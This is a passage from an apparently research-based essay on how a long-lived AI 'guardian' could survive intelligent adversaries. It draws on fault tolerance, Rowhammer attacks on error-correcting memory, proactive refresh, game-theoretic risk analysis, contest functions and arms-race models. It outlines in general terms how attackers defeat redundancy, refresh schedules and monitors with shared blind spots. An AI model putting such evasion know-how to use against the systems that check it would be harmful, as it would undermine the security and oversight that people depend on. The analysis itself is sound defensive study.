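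These figures understate the danger to a guardian, because the test cases were random. An input that defeated eight programs at once turned up only twice in a million tries, which hardly matters if inputs arrive by chance, but an opponent who finds such an input can send it every time. Protection against an opponent depends on how long it takes to find a shared failure, which random testing does little to measure. An opponent might also exploit the response to disagreement. Stopping the trains at Gothenburg is safe when the two programs disagree occasionally, but anyone who could make the programs disagree at will could keep the trains stopped. A guardian that stands down whenever its copies disagree would be open to the same attack.

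Testing cannot settle whether the copies are independent enough, either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the reliability life-critical systems need, no experiment can justify assuming independence, and the informal arguments for it are too weak to justify it instead. At the five-copy guardian's yearly risk of 10⁻⁸, for example, observing even one failure would take about a hundred million years of operation, or a hundred million test guardians running for a year.

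Writing N versions takes about N times as much work as writing one, which used to be another obstacle. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so easy to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. A guardian could presumably write thousands of versions for itself. But since students at two universities made the same mistakes, a single AI, or several AIs trained on much the same text, probably wouldn't do better merely by writing the program again.

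### Memory errors on purpose

Error-correcting computer memory is designed to protect against random faults rather than an opponent. Memory chips store bits as electric charges, and occasionally a stray particle flips one. Servers therefore use memory that adds check bits to each small block of data. The usual design repairs one flipped bit in a block and raises an alarm if there are two. Three or more may go undetected, but stray particles will hardly ever hit the same block three times before the memory repairs the first flip.

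Researchers have known since 2014 how to flip bits deliberately. Reading certain rows of a memory chip over and over disturbs the charges in neighbouring rows, so a program can change data that it has no permission to touch. In 2019 Cojocar and colleagues showed that error correction does not reliably stop such attacks, as many people had expected it to. Correcting an error makes a read slightly slower, so an attacker can flip single bits harmlessly and measure the delay to learn which ones flip easily. The attacker can then flip several of them in the same block at once, in a combination that the check bits miss. In 2025 other researchers carried out attacks of this kind on servers with a newer generation of error-correcting memory.

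The check bits worked as designed throughout. They made the attack slower and more difficult, which is worth having. But the designers had assumed that several bits in one block would rarely flip together, and the attacker made this happen deliberately. The defence even helped the attacker a little, because each successful correction revealed something about the chip.

### Taking the copies one at a time

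So far, the opponent has had to corrupt enough copies within one year, because engineers replaced the broken ones at the end of it. A patient opponent may instead take over copies one at a time and leave each running normally, so that the engineers see no reason to replace them.

Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung studied opponents who move from machine to machine in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (1991). Such an opponent may control only a few machines at any moment but can reach all of them over time. A design that tolerates ten corrupted machines in total will therefore eventually fail, while one that tolerates ten at a time may survive if something keeps removing the opponent from the machines it has taken.

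*How Resilient are Distributed f Fault/Intrusion-Tolerant Systems?* (Sousa, Neves and Veríssimo, 2005) applied this idea to the standard guarantee that a system will keep working as long as no more than f of its machines fail. The follow-up, *On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (2006), states the problem formally. The guarantee holds only if the time the system has to run (its execution time) is shorter than the time until f + 1 machines have failed (its exhaustion time). If the system has to run indefinitely and its exhaustion time has any upper limit, the guarantee cannot hold.

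People had run such systems successfully for years, but Sousa and colleagues explain that until recently the systems had faced only accidental faults. These are random, so a careful designer could estimate how many to expect and allow for them. An attacker can choose the pattern of faults. If an opponent takes over one machine a month, a system of 31 machines that can tolerate ten compromised ones fails in the eleventh month. A system of 301 machines, nearly ten times as many, can tolerate a hundred and fails in the 101st month, about seven and a half years later.

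Regular refreshing works much better. At fixed intervals, every machine restarts from a clean copy of its software, whether or not anyone suspects it. Sousa and colleagues prove that the number of corrupted machines never exceeds f if

$$T_{\text{interval}} + T_{\text{refresh}} < T_{\text{exhaustion}}$$

where the terms on the left are the time between refreshes and the time a refresh takes (including any delay between the machines), and the term on the right is the shortest time in which f + 1 machines can fail. If the 31 machines refresh every week, an opponent who needs a month for each of them never gets near eleven. A working system by Castro and Liskov (2000), in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, has the same property: it can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of its machines are faulty within any one short window.

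Refreshing also works for secrets. Storing copies of a secret key on five machines gives a thief five places to steal it from. Secret sharing avoids this by splitting the key into pieces that are useless on their own. In the simplest version, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each machine stores one other point on the line. A thief with any two points can draw the line and find the secret, but a thief with only one learns nothing about it. Someone could still steal one point this year and another ten years later, so the machines periodically replace their points with points on a new line through the same secret and delete the old ones. A thief who then steals a new point can't combine it with an old one to find the secret, because the two lie on different lines.

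The proof about refreshing depends on assumptions that a capable opponent would try to break, including that refreshes happen on time. In a network without guaranteed delivery times, an attacker can delay the messages that trigger refreshes, and Sousa and colleagues show that refreshing then guarantees nothing. They propose giving the job to separate, protected hardware with its own network, which they assume never fails or fails only in a limited number of places. That makes the refreshing hardware the most valuable target in the system. Castro and Liskov found that an attacker who floods the network can lengthen the window during which faults build up, although the system can detect this.

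The proof also assumes that corrupting another f + 1 machines always takes at least as long as it did the first time. Refreshing cleans the machines, but the opponent remembers how the last break-in worked. If the clean copy contains the same flaw, the second break-in may take minutes even if the first took a month.

### When redundancy still works

Redundancy can therefore protect a guardian from an opponent with limited means if the guardian's copies are different enough and it refreshes them quickly enough.

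Diversity makes an attack harder because the opponent must find several flaws instead of one, much as doctors combine medicines so that a microbe must resist all of them at once. It works best together with refreshing. A refresh can install different software from last time, or rearrange the program's layout in memory, so that the opponent's old method no longer works. But diversity helps only where the opponent has to defeat several copies. If stealing any one copy is enough, an opponent facing five designs can attack the weakest.

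The 1986 experiment also suggests that having different people write each program doesn't reliably produce different mistakes. Knight and Leveson recommended the approach of hardware engineers, who look for ways all the parts could fail together and change the designs until those are gone or very unlikely, rather than trusting separately produced designs to differ in the right ways. A guardian could do the same by attacking itself before anyone else does. This would lower the floor in the table at the start of this section, though the guardian could never be sure by how much.

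Refreshing leaves some risk even if it works perfectly. Suppose four machines can tolerate one corrupt member, and each has a 10% chance per year of being compromised by an intruder, independently of the others. With a yearly refresh, the chance that two are corrupt at once is about 5% a year. A monthly refresh reduces it to 0.5%, and a daily refresh to less than 0.02%. But at any fixed interval the hazard is constant, so the guardian will still fail eventually. To make the hazard fall over time, the guardian must keep shortening the interval or adding machines, and shared vulnerabilities must also become rarer.

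Every guarantee in this section depends on an assumed limit to the opponent's means. The assumption may be that the opponent can flip less than a quarter of the bits, control less than a third of the machines, or corrupt machines no faster than a certain rate. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues note in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery* that refreshing protects a system only up to a rate of faults that its designers assume when they deploy it. That may be a reasonable guess for a system with a working life of ten years, but a guardian would have to guess for millions of years. Suppose its 31 machines refresh once a month and an opponent needs eleven months to take over eleven of them. If opponents halve that time every century, they will be faster than the refresh after about 350 years.

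## How an attacker's choices set the risk

The chance that someone will attack a guardian, and the chance that the attack will succeed, both depend on choices that an opponent will make after looking at the guardian's defences. Engineers therefore can't measure these chances the way they measure a memory chip's failure rate, by running ten thousand chips for a year.

Analysts usually judge a safety measure by estimating the risk, adding the measure to their model, and running the model again with the threat unchanged. Bier, Cox and Azaiez (2009), in the opening chapter of *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*, explain that this works for storms and worn-out valves, but usually makes a measure look much better than it is against an intelligent opponent, who can adapt to it. Suppose every American post office had installed equipment to sterilise anthrax, and the public knew about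 it. The next attacker might have sent the anthrax by Federal Express instead, but an analyst who reran the old model would have counted that attack as prevented.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Many analyses of security risk rely on one formula:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Threat} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Consequence}$$

Threat is the chance of an attack in a given period, vulnerability is the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. If a chemical plant faces a 1% chance of attack each year, an attack has a 20% chance of success, and a successful attack would kill 500 people, multiplying the three gives a risk of one expected death a year. The US Department of Homeland Security has used a version of this formula for chemical plants.

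Bier, Cox and Azaiez object that multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when the three terms are correlated, as they will be if attackers prefer targets that are both weak and valuable. Suppose there is one attack a year on one of two sites. An attack on the first site would succeed 90% of the time and kill 100 people, while an attack on the second would succeed 10% of the time and kill ten. On average, a site has a threat of 0.5, a vulnerability of 0.5 and a consequence of 55 deaths, so the formula gives about 14 deaths a year per site, or 28 for the two. But an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible will choose the first site every time, so the expected toll is 90 deaths a year.

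Using separate figures for each site would fix the arithmetic, but someone still has to estimate the threat to each one, and acting on those estimates can make them wrong. If the defender rates a site as highly threatened and guards it heavily, the attacker goes elsewhere, possibly to a site left lightly guarded because its threat estimate was low.

For example, suppose a guardian has two data centres but only enough inspectors to protect one at a time. Losing centre A would be twice as bad for the guardian, and twice as good for the opponent, as losing centre B. If the inspectors always stay at A, the opponent attacks B, and if they move to B, the opponent attacks A. No fixed plan is stable for either side, so both have to choose at random. The guardian does best to protect A two-thirds of the time, which makes the two centres equally attractive to attack. The opponent does best to attack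 A only one-third of the time, even though A is more valuable. That one-third is a valid probability, but it results from both sides' choices, so nobody could have estimated it beforehand from the opponent's past behaviour and then used it to decide where to send the inspectors.

Vulnerability is also hard to estimate, because attackers who meet an obstacle can change their plans partway through. Their chance of success depends on what they know and what else they have prepared. Defending a target may even attract attacks, since defeating a strong defence brings more prestige. This could matter a good deal for a guardian, which would presumably be the most prestigious target.

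Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, is the obvious alternative. Bier, Cox and Azaiez recommend it only in moderation, because full game-theoretic models often require both sides to be impossibly good at calculation and to know each other's aims. Experiments also show that such models predict real behaviour poorly, even in simple bargaining games. Bier and her colleagues prefer a simpler model that doesn't need an estimate of threat. The defender chooses first, and the attacker sees the defences and picks the most damaging response, so the defender chooses the defences that make this response least damaging.

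### The dispute over bioterrorism

The argument had practical consequences in 2008, when a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism. The department had used an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event, branches into what could happen at each later step, and gives every branch a probability. Engineers developed event trees for accidents, such as those at nuclear reactors, but some of the events in the bioterrorism tree were decisions by terrorists.

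The committee's report, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, criticised the department for treating terrorists' decisions as random events. In the assessment, the chance that terrorists would choose a particular attack did not depend on how much damage it would do, although real terrorists look for attacks that are likely to achieve their aims. Among other repairs, the committee suggested keeping the tree but replacing each random branch for a terrorist's decision with the choice that does the most damage. It also suggested having people play the terrorists in exercises, which is a cheap way to learn what the defenders have overlooked. The committee said nobody should base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the faults.

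Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended event trees in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that terrorism risk analysis was too new for any single method to meet every need, and that probabilistic methods deserved a place among the others. Their position is defensible because, as Merrick and Parnell (2011) explain in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, an analyst can represent a terrorist's decision either as a decision or as something the defender is uncertain about. A chess player can sensibly put a 70% chance on the opponent taking the bishop while knowing that the opponent will choose the move deliberately.

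Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that terrorists research their options before choosing and may learn things the defender does not know. In a further response to Ezell, they argued that a defender cannot produce valid probabilities for actions that depend on knowledge the defender lacks. They recommended defences that hold up reasonably well against many possible attacks.

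Probabilistic analysis was widely used in practice, at least for a time. Detlof von Winterfeldt, one of Ezell's co-authors, said in a seminar reported by The Regulatory Review that it had become the department's predominant approach. But on the main point, Brown and Cox have the stronger argument when defences change, because a probability estimated under the old defences is a poor guide to how attackers will behave under new ones.

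A middle way is to make the probability of each attack depend on the defence. In the adversarial risk analysis of Rios and Rios Insua, the defender models the attacker's decision, including uncertainty about what the attacker wants and believes, and uses the model to estimate how likely each attack is under a given defence.

### The contest function

To work out how an attacker would respond to a defence, one needs a rule that turns the efforts of the two sides into a chance of success. Economists call such a rule a contest function. The most common one, which Hausken (2007) applies to attacks on infrastructure in *Protecting Complex Infrastructures Against Strategic Attackers*, is

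$$p = \frac{a^m}{a^m + d^m}$$

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, a is the attacker's effort, d is the defender's effort, and m measures how decisive an advantage in effort is. With m = 1, an attacker whose effort is 1 has a 10% chance against a defender whose effort is 9. If both double their efforts, the chance is still 10%, because only the ratio of their efforts matters.

When m is 0, effort makes no difference and every attack has an even chance of success. As m grows, the side that makes more effort wins more reliably, and in the limit it always wins. If the attacker's effort is 1 and the defender's is 9, raising m from 1 to 2 cuts the attacker's chance from 10% to 1.2%. Hausken illustrates low m with the First World War, when trenches and machine guns made contests indecisive, and high m with the Second, when tanks and aircraft let the stronger side concentrate its force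 and win outright.

The value of m matters a lot when a guardian wants very low risk. To hold an attacker to one chance in a million, the guardian must outspend the attacker a million to one if m is 1, but only a thousand to one if m is 2.

In one common alternative contest function, the attacker's chance depends on the difference between the two efforts. If efforts of 1 and 9 again give the attacker a 10% chance, doubling both efforts lowers it to 1.2%, because the gap grows from 8 to 16. Hausken says only evidence can settle which form fits a given conflict, and nobody has such evidence for contests between superintelligences.

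The attacker also chooses a. Suppose success is worth 100 to an attacker who can see the defence, m is 1, and effort is measured in the same units as the prize. The attacker then picks the effort that maximises

$$100 \cdot \frac{a}{a+d} - a$$

The attacker's best choice is √(100d) − d when d is below 100, and zero when d is 100 or more. The table compares this attacker with a fixed threat, such as a storm, that always strikes with a force of 9.

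| Defence | Chance that the fixed threat succeeds | Attacker's best effort | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9 | 90% |
| 25 | 26% | 25 | 50% |
| 49 | 16% | 21 | 30% |
| 81 | 10% | 9 | 10% |
| 100 | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 2% | 0 | 0 |

When the defence increases from 1 to 25, the attacker nearly triples its effort, so the risk falls only from 90% to 50%. An analyst who treated the attacker like a storm, whose force doesn't depend on the defence, would underestimate the remaining risk at 26%. When the defence is 100, the attacker gives up, and the same analyst would overestimate the risk at 8%.

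### Chains and spares

An attacker can choose which of a guardian's many parts to attack. Hausken's *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (2007) applies the contest function to each part separately, and both sides decide at the same time how much to spend on each. A series system fails if the attacker defeats any one part, while a parallel system fails only if the attacker defeats them all.

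Series systems favour the attacker. In Hausken's solution, on any given part, both sides spend the same fraction of the value they each place on the whole system. If survival is worth ten times as much to the guardian as its fall is to the attacker, and effort costs both the same, the guardian outspends the attacker ten to one on every part. With m = 1, each part has a 10/11 chance of holding, but a series of eleven parts has only a 35% chance.

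The attacker can also shift effort between the parts of a chain. If one part becomes harder to attack, the attacker turns to another, and the defender has to strengthen that one too. The defender has much less freedom to shift effort, because any neglected part would be open to attack.

In a parallel system the advantages are reversed. The attacker has to spread effort over every part, while the defender can concentrate on those that take the fewest resources to protect. Hausken finds that as the number of parallel parts grows without limit, the defender keeps the full value of the system and the attacker gets nothing. This holds even if several groups of parallel parts form a chain, as long as the number of groups is finite.

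Giving each part its own spare is also better than building a spare copy of the whole chain. Suppose a system needs two parts, and each part or spare has an even chance of surviving an attack. With a spare for each part, the system survives 56% of the time. With two complete chains, it survives 44% of the time, because losing one part makes the other part of the same chain useless.

All of this assumes that the attacker has to fight for each part separately. If parts are strongly linked, Hausken treats them as a single larger part, so a million copies of a guardian that share a vulnerability count as one. Whether copies are in series or in parallel also depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker must defeat every copy to destroy the guardian, but may need to defeat only one to steal its secrets.

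In a comment on the paper, Kovenock and Roberson (2012) identified a mistake in Hausken's solution. For many values of the costs, stakes and m, Hausken's formulas give one side a negative payoff. Hausken concluded that this side would give up and the other would win for certain at almost no cost. But when both sides move at once, neither can count on the other giving up. If the attacker were certain to stay away, the defender would spend almost nothing, and then a very small attack would succeed.

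In these cases at least one side has to act at random. Kovenock and Roberson reproduce a solution by Clark and Konrad for m = 1. Applied to a parallel system of n parts, where n is at least 3 and both sides have equal stakes and costs, it has the defender spend a little on every part. The attacker usually stays away, but with a chance of 1/(n − 1) attacks every part with n − 1 times the defender's effort. The chance that the whole system falls is therefore

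$$\frac{1}{n-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n$$

The risk is 15% for three parts, 3.9% for ten and 0.37% for a hundred. It still tends to zero as parts are added, but ten times as many parts reduce it only about tenfold. If each part failed at random with an even chance, ten parts would bring the risk down to 0.1%, and a hundred would make it negligible.

People don't follow such solutions exactly. Kovenock and Roberson report experiments on a chain of four targets. When the side that spent more on a target always won it, over 80% of attackers attacked only one target, as the theory predicts. When the contests followed the function with m = 1, almost 45% still attacked only one, although in theory they should have attacked all four.

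### Attackers who switch targets

Airport security provides the best-known evidence that real attackers switch. Hijackings fell sharply after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. But Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, found that kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations rose, using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. According to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders found that other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one, so the total number of incidents did not change.

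A later review pooled five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US National Institute of Justice website, tighter security was associated with about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant. This is consistent with attackers replacing all the prevented hijackings with other attacks but doesn't prove that they did, because the studies covered much the same years and could have missed a moderate overall benefit. Public Safety Canada, summarising the same research, warns that there is almost no high-quality evidence on whether counter-terrorism measures work.

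A defence can still reduce risk when attackers are able to switch methods, because they presumably try their best option first and blocking it leaves them with one they like less. If an opponent has five ways to attack a guardian, with chances of success of 10%, 9%, 8%, 7% and 6%, blocking the best one reduces the risk from 10% to 9%. An analyst who ignored switching would credit the defence with a reduction of ten percentage points. To eliminate the risk, the guardian must block all five methods and any others the opponent may know.

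The attacker's second choice can also be worse for the victims. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that terrorists who turned from well-protected buildings to people may have carried out fewer attacks but done more harm to people. Guikema, in the book edited by Bier and Azaiez, cites models in which vigorous campaigns against terrorism push terrorists towards more spectacular attacks.

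### Attackers who give up

An attacker may stop if no attack is worthwhile. In the table above, this happens when the defence reaches 100, the value of the prize. Beyond that point, each unit of effort adds less than one unit of expected gain, so any attack takes more effort than it returns on average.

Protection can deter an attacker, but not a storm. In Gordon and Loeb's standard economic model of spending on computer security, the chance of an attempted attack is fixed, and spending can bring the chance of a breach as close to zero as one likes without ever reaching it. Willemson points out in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that enough spending can remove some threats completely, and adapts the model to allow for this. But when the risk comes from an attacker's choices, it can vanish even if the defence is imperfect, because nobody tries to break it.

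The risk in the table falls smoothly to zero when m = 1, but it drops suddenly when m = 2, because the attacker gives up once the defence reaches 50, half the value of the prize. Just below that level, the best attack still has about an even chance of success, so a small improvement in the defence takes the risk from about one half to zero. A small fall in the cost of attacking, or a small rise in the value of the prize, would then bring the risk back to about one half.

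Deterrence can also work when the defender cannot see the attacker. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) study this in *FlipIt*, a game in which two players compete for control of one resource, such as a computer or a secret key. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, which deducts a fixed amount from that player's score. Players find out who has control only when they move. Each tries to hold the resource for as long as possible with as few moves as possible. The defender's moves are like the regular refreshes in the previous section.

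Suppose a break-in is worthwhile to the attacker only if it gives more than ten days of control. An attacker who breaks in at a random point between the defender's refreshes of the machine keeps control for half the interval on average. Breaking in is therefore worthwhile if the defender refreshes every thirty days, which gives the attacker fifteen days of control on average, but not if the defender refreshes every nineteen days, which gives nine and a half. An attacker who knows the schedule can break in just after each refresh and keep control for the whole interval, so the defender must refresh more often than every ten days to deter the attack.

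In FlipIt, a refresh returns full control to the defender. But an opponent who needed only an hour of control over a guardian to change its goals permanently, or to release a plague, would not care how soon the next refresh came. Refreshing would deter such an opponent only if it made breaking in take too many resources or made success too unlikely.

### Opponents that deterrence does not reach

To be deterred, an opponent has to notice the defence, weigh what it could lose by attacking against what it could gain, and have a better option. Accidents and pathogens meet none of these conditions, so they can't be deterred. An opponent who wrongly believes that the guardian is weak won't be deterred either, so a guardian that hides its defences to make them harder to defeat also gives up some deterrence.

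Some opponents have nothing to lose. Sagan and Ostro's example was Hitler in 1945, and a rival AI that expects the guardian to shut it down whatever it does might be in the same position. Others may want the guardian gone so badly that no loss would deter them. Threats of punishment have a mixed record even against ordinary opponents. Enders and Sandler found that the tougher American policy of the 1980s, which included two new laws and an air strike on Libya, had no noticeable long-term effect on terrorism against American interests.

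Attackers are also hard to deter when each attempt costs them almost nothing. Someone who can run a million automated attacks for the price of the electricity will find even a tiny chance of success worth taking. The guardian can make each attempt more expensive, or trace and punish attackers, but an attacker who leaves no trace has no reason to fear punishment.

A guardian that lasts for millions of years will meet many opponents, and its deterrence has to work on the most determined of them. Suppose a new opponent appears every century, one in a thousand cannot be deterred, and each of those has a 1% chance of success. Even if the guardian deterred all the others, it would survive for about ten million years on average. Stronger deterrence would extend that time only if it also worked on some of the remaining opponents or made their attacks less likely to succeed.

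## Arms races and the Red Queen

The analysis so far assumes that each side chooses its effort once. Over centuries, both sides also improve, and a lock that no burglar could open in one century may be easy to open in the next. Whether a guardian's hazard falls therefore depends on which side improves faster.

### The growth-rate condition

Suppose the attacker's capability a grows at a steady rate g_a, and the defender's capability d at a steady rate g_d. Putting both into the contest function gives the chance that an attack at time t succeeds:

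$$p(t) = \frac{a^m}{a^m+d^m} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{d_0}{a_0}\right)^m e^{\,m(g_d-g_a)t}}$$

Here a₀ and d₀ are the starting capabilities. Only the difference between the two growth rates matters. If they are equal, p never changes, however far both sides advance. If the defender grows faster, p soon shrinks by a nearly fixed fraction each century, which is fast enough to keep the total hazard over all time finite. If the defender grows more slowly, p rises towards 1.

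When the defender is faster and opponents attack λ times a century on average, the hazard summed over all time is approximately

$$\frac{\lambda\, p_0}{m\,(g_d-g_a)}$$

where p₀ is the chance of success at the start (the approximation is good when p₀ is small). A guardian can reduce this total by starting out safer or by pulling away faster. The table assumes one attack a century on average, m = 1 and a starting chance of 1%.

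| Defender's growth rate minus attacker's, per century | Chance that an attack succeeds after 10,000 years | Guardian survives 10,000 years | 100,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 percentage points | 0.00005% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| +1 point | 0.4% | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| +0.1 point | 0.9% | 39% | 0.2% | 0.004% |
| 0 | 1% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| −1 point | 2.7% | 18% | almost 0 | 0 |

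A permanent lead in growth therefore makes permanent survival possible, but a tiny lead helps very little. With a lead of a tenth of a point, the guardian's first 10,000 years look almost the same as they would with no lead, so nobody could tell from its record whether it had one.

The condition becomes stricter if the number of attackers also grows. If attacks become more frequent at a rate n, the defender needs m(g_d − g_a) to exceed n. In an earlier example, the number of people able to cause a catastrophe doubled every century, which makes n about 0.69. With m = 1, the defender would then have to outgrow each attacker by more than 69 percentage points a century to have any chance of lasting forever.

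Growth also has to continue. Suppose the guardian with a lead of one point survives for 100,000 years, and then both sides run out of improvements. Each attack would then have about one chance in two million of succeeding, and the hazard would stop falling. The guardian would have only about a 1% chance of lasting another billion years.

The argument so far uses a contest function in which the ratio of the two sides' efforts decides the outcome, so a level race keeps risk constant. If the outcome depends on the difference instead, equal proportional growth increasingly favors whichever side starts ahead. In the earlier example, doubling both efforts lowered the attacker's chance from 10% to 1.2%, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.015%.

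### Two models of AI attack and defence

The formula treats the two capabilities as separate, but attackers can also aim their improvements at the defence itself. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) adds this effect to a contest function for cyberattacks that use AI. When attackers invest in AI, their attacks become stronger and the defender's existing tools become less effective, for instance because attackers learn to evade a particular detector. Installing more tools gives attackers more to undermine, so a better defence can at first give them a reason to invest more.

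Defenders can attack their own systems and repair the weaknesses they find. Bono expects this to help but not to cancel the attackers' advantage. Attackers can use a weakness as soon as they find it, whereas defenders have to change a running system without breaking it, often in many places.

In this model, each side keeps adjusting its investment to the other's until both settle at levels that don't depend on where they started. The chance of a breach then stays constant. A defender who starts late reaches the same levels but suffers more breaches before getting there. The result requires diminishing returns to attack and defences that don't decay too quickly as attackers invest. If defences decay exponentially, the race may have several equilibria.

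The level of the constant risk depends partly on how much the defender has to lose. For a given level of attack, the chance of a breach is inversely proportional to the square root of the value the defender places on avoiding one. A guardian that valued its survival a hundred times as much would accept a tenth of the risk. To cut the risk from 1% to one in a million this way, it would have to value survival a hundred million times as much.

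Bono's main result is about defenders with many places to protect. His measure is the amount by which a little more attack raises the risk, divided by the amount by which a little more defence lowers it. Below 1, extra effort helps the defender more. Let r be this ratio when there is only one place to attack. If there are N places and the defender has to divide a fixed amount of attention among them, the ratio at the start of the race is

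$$R_0 = \frac{rN}{1+\gamma(N-1)}$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how far a warning in one place helps to protect the others. With r = 0.5 and ten places, the ratio is 5 if warnings aren't shared at all, 0.9 if γ is one half, and 0.5 if γ is 1, the same as for a single place. A guardian under one command could presumably share warnings among all its sites. Separate companies share too few, because most of the benefit goes to others. Even perfect sharing won't stop an attacker who comes in through a common supplier, though it may help to catch the attacker afterwards.

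Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a less settled picture. The two work at the US Federal Reserve and are concerned with attacks on banks that rely on AI agents. They distinguish detection, which means noticing an attack and responding, from prevention, which means removing the opportunity, for example by withdrawing a password or deleting a dangerous function. Detection is useless against harm that nobody can reverse, so the hazard of irreversible harm depends only on the attacker's capability a and the accumulated stock of prevention P:

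$$h = h_0\, a\, e^{-\theta P}$$

The constant θ measures how much each unit of prevention helps. If attackers' capability grows at a rate g, the defender can keep this hazard constant by adding g/θ units of prevention a year. When capability doubles every year and θ is 1, it must add about 0.69 units a year. Detection, by contrast, has to double every year to keep up with the same attackers. If the defender can remove a dangerous ability completely, it only has to do so once to be safe from everyone who might have used that ability, however clever they become.

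In the model, prevention also reduces harm indirectly, because attackers who expect to gain less from an attack invest less in getting better at it. With θ = 1, a unit of prevention therefore cuts expected harm by 86% instead of 63%.

More capable attackers also find new opportunities. When Nagaraj and Lee include this effect, the stock of prevention wears away faster as attackers improve. The race then has an unstable balance point. If the defender is slightly ahead, prevention outpaces the new opportunities, the attackers' capability decays, and the hazard tends to zero. In one simulated run, the hazard fell by twenty orders of magnitude. If the defender is slightly behind, the stock of prevention runs out and the hazard grows without limit.

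The two models thus differ on whether a race between AIs settles down because they make different assumptions about technology. In Bono's model, what a unit of investment buys never changes, and the attacker gets diminishing returns. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, attackers' capability grows at a rate proportional to its current level. Bono's assumption is reasonable for a few years of competition with a given generation of tools. Over the centuries that matter for a guardian, what a unit of investment buys will surely change, so a steady state looks less likely. But the formal results in both models concern one attacker and one defender, and neither model uses measured values. Nagaraj and Lee call the growth rate of attackers' AI capability the binding unknown.

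They also qualify the advice to share warnings. If all of a guardian's monitors run on the same AI model, they have the same blind spots. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, averaging reports from a thousand monitors is no more accurate than averaging reports from ten independent ones.

For a race that someone has actually run, there is a small experiment with learning programs. In Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, four defenders try to hold one end of a board against units that an attacker designs and sends towards them. When both sides acted at random, the defenders lasted 19 steps on average. After 500 practice games against a random attacker, they lasted 216. Defenders who had practised against an attacker that was learning too lasted only 83 steps, although they had become far better at teamwork. They spread out to meet several threats in 93% of games, compared with 13%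 for those who had faced random attacks. An engineer who tested defenders only against random attacks would have expected them to last 2.6 times as long. (Hill compared the sides after a single amount of practice, so the experiment doesn't show which side was improving faster.)

### How quickly insurgents learn

Wars provide real data on opponents who learn. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) measured the intervals between days on which insurgents killed coalition soldiers, separately for each province of Afghanistan and Iraq. They did the same for attacks by terrorist groups around the world. The intervals roughly followed a simple rule:

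$$\tau_n = \tau_1\, n^{-b}$$

The first interval is τ₁ and the nth is τₙ. When b is positive, the intervals get shorter. If the first interval is 100 days and b is 0.5, the tenth is 32 days and the hundredth is 10. When b is zero the intervals stay the same, and when b is negative they get longer. The first interval and b were related across provinces, so the earliest attacks gave some indication of the later pace.

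The Monkey Cage (2011), a political science blog, describes the theory behind the rule as an arms race between an insurgent "Red Queen" and a military "Blue King", each constantly adapting to the other. Johnson and colleagues assume that the pace of attacks depends on how far the insurgents are ahead. In the simplest version, a coin toss after each attack decides whether their lead grows or shrinks by one step. The typical distance from the starting point after n tosses grows as the square root of n, which gives b = 0.5. Insurgents can therefore attack faster and faster without any systematic advantage in learning, if luck sometimes puts them ahead and they use the lead.

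If b is negative, the defenders are winning, but under this rule the attacks never stop. With b = −0.5, the hundredth interval is ten times as long as the first, yet the rate of attacks falls only in inverse proportion to the cube root of time. However negative b is, the rate never falls as steeply as 1/t, so the expected number of attacks grows without limit. Unlike an army, a guardian that one successful attack could destroy cannot tolerate this.

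This comes from a formula fitted to a few years of war, and extending it over centuries would be rash. The intervals also depend on more than skill. Insurgents may kill soldiers more often because more soldiers have arrived, or because the army has moved into their territory.

### Van Valen's law

The fossil record covers much longer contests. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen published *A New Evolutionary Law*, which used the lifespans of 25,000 taxa (named groups of organisms, such as species, genera or families), according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. Van Valen concluded that within a group of similar organisms, a taxon's chance of extinction doesn't depend on how long it has already existed. Lineages don't become more resistant or more vulnerable to extinction over time, according to University of Chicago's *Leigh Van Valen,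 evolutionary theorist and paleobiology pioneer, 1935-2010*.

The evidence came from survivorship plots, which show how many taxa in a group lasted at least one million years, at least two million, and so on. The counts are on a logarithmic scale, so each halving takes up the same distance. If a group of 1,000 genera loses half its members every seven million years, 500 last at least seven million years, 250 at least fourteen million and 125 at least twenty-one million. These points lie on a straight line whose slope gives the hazard. The line would bend downwards if genera became more likely to go extinct as they aged, and flatten out if they became less likely to. Van Valen's lines were close to straight, although steeper for some groups than for others.

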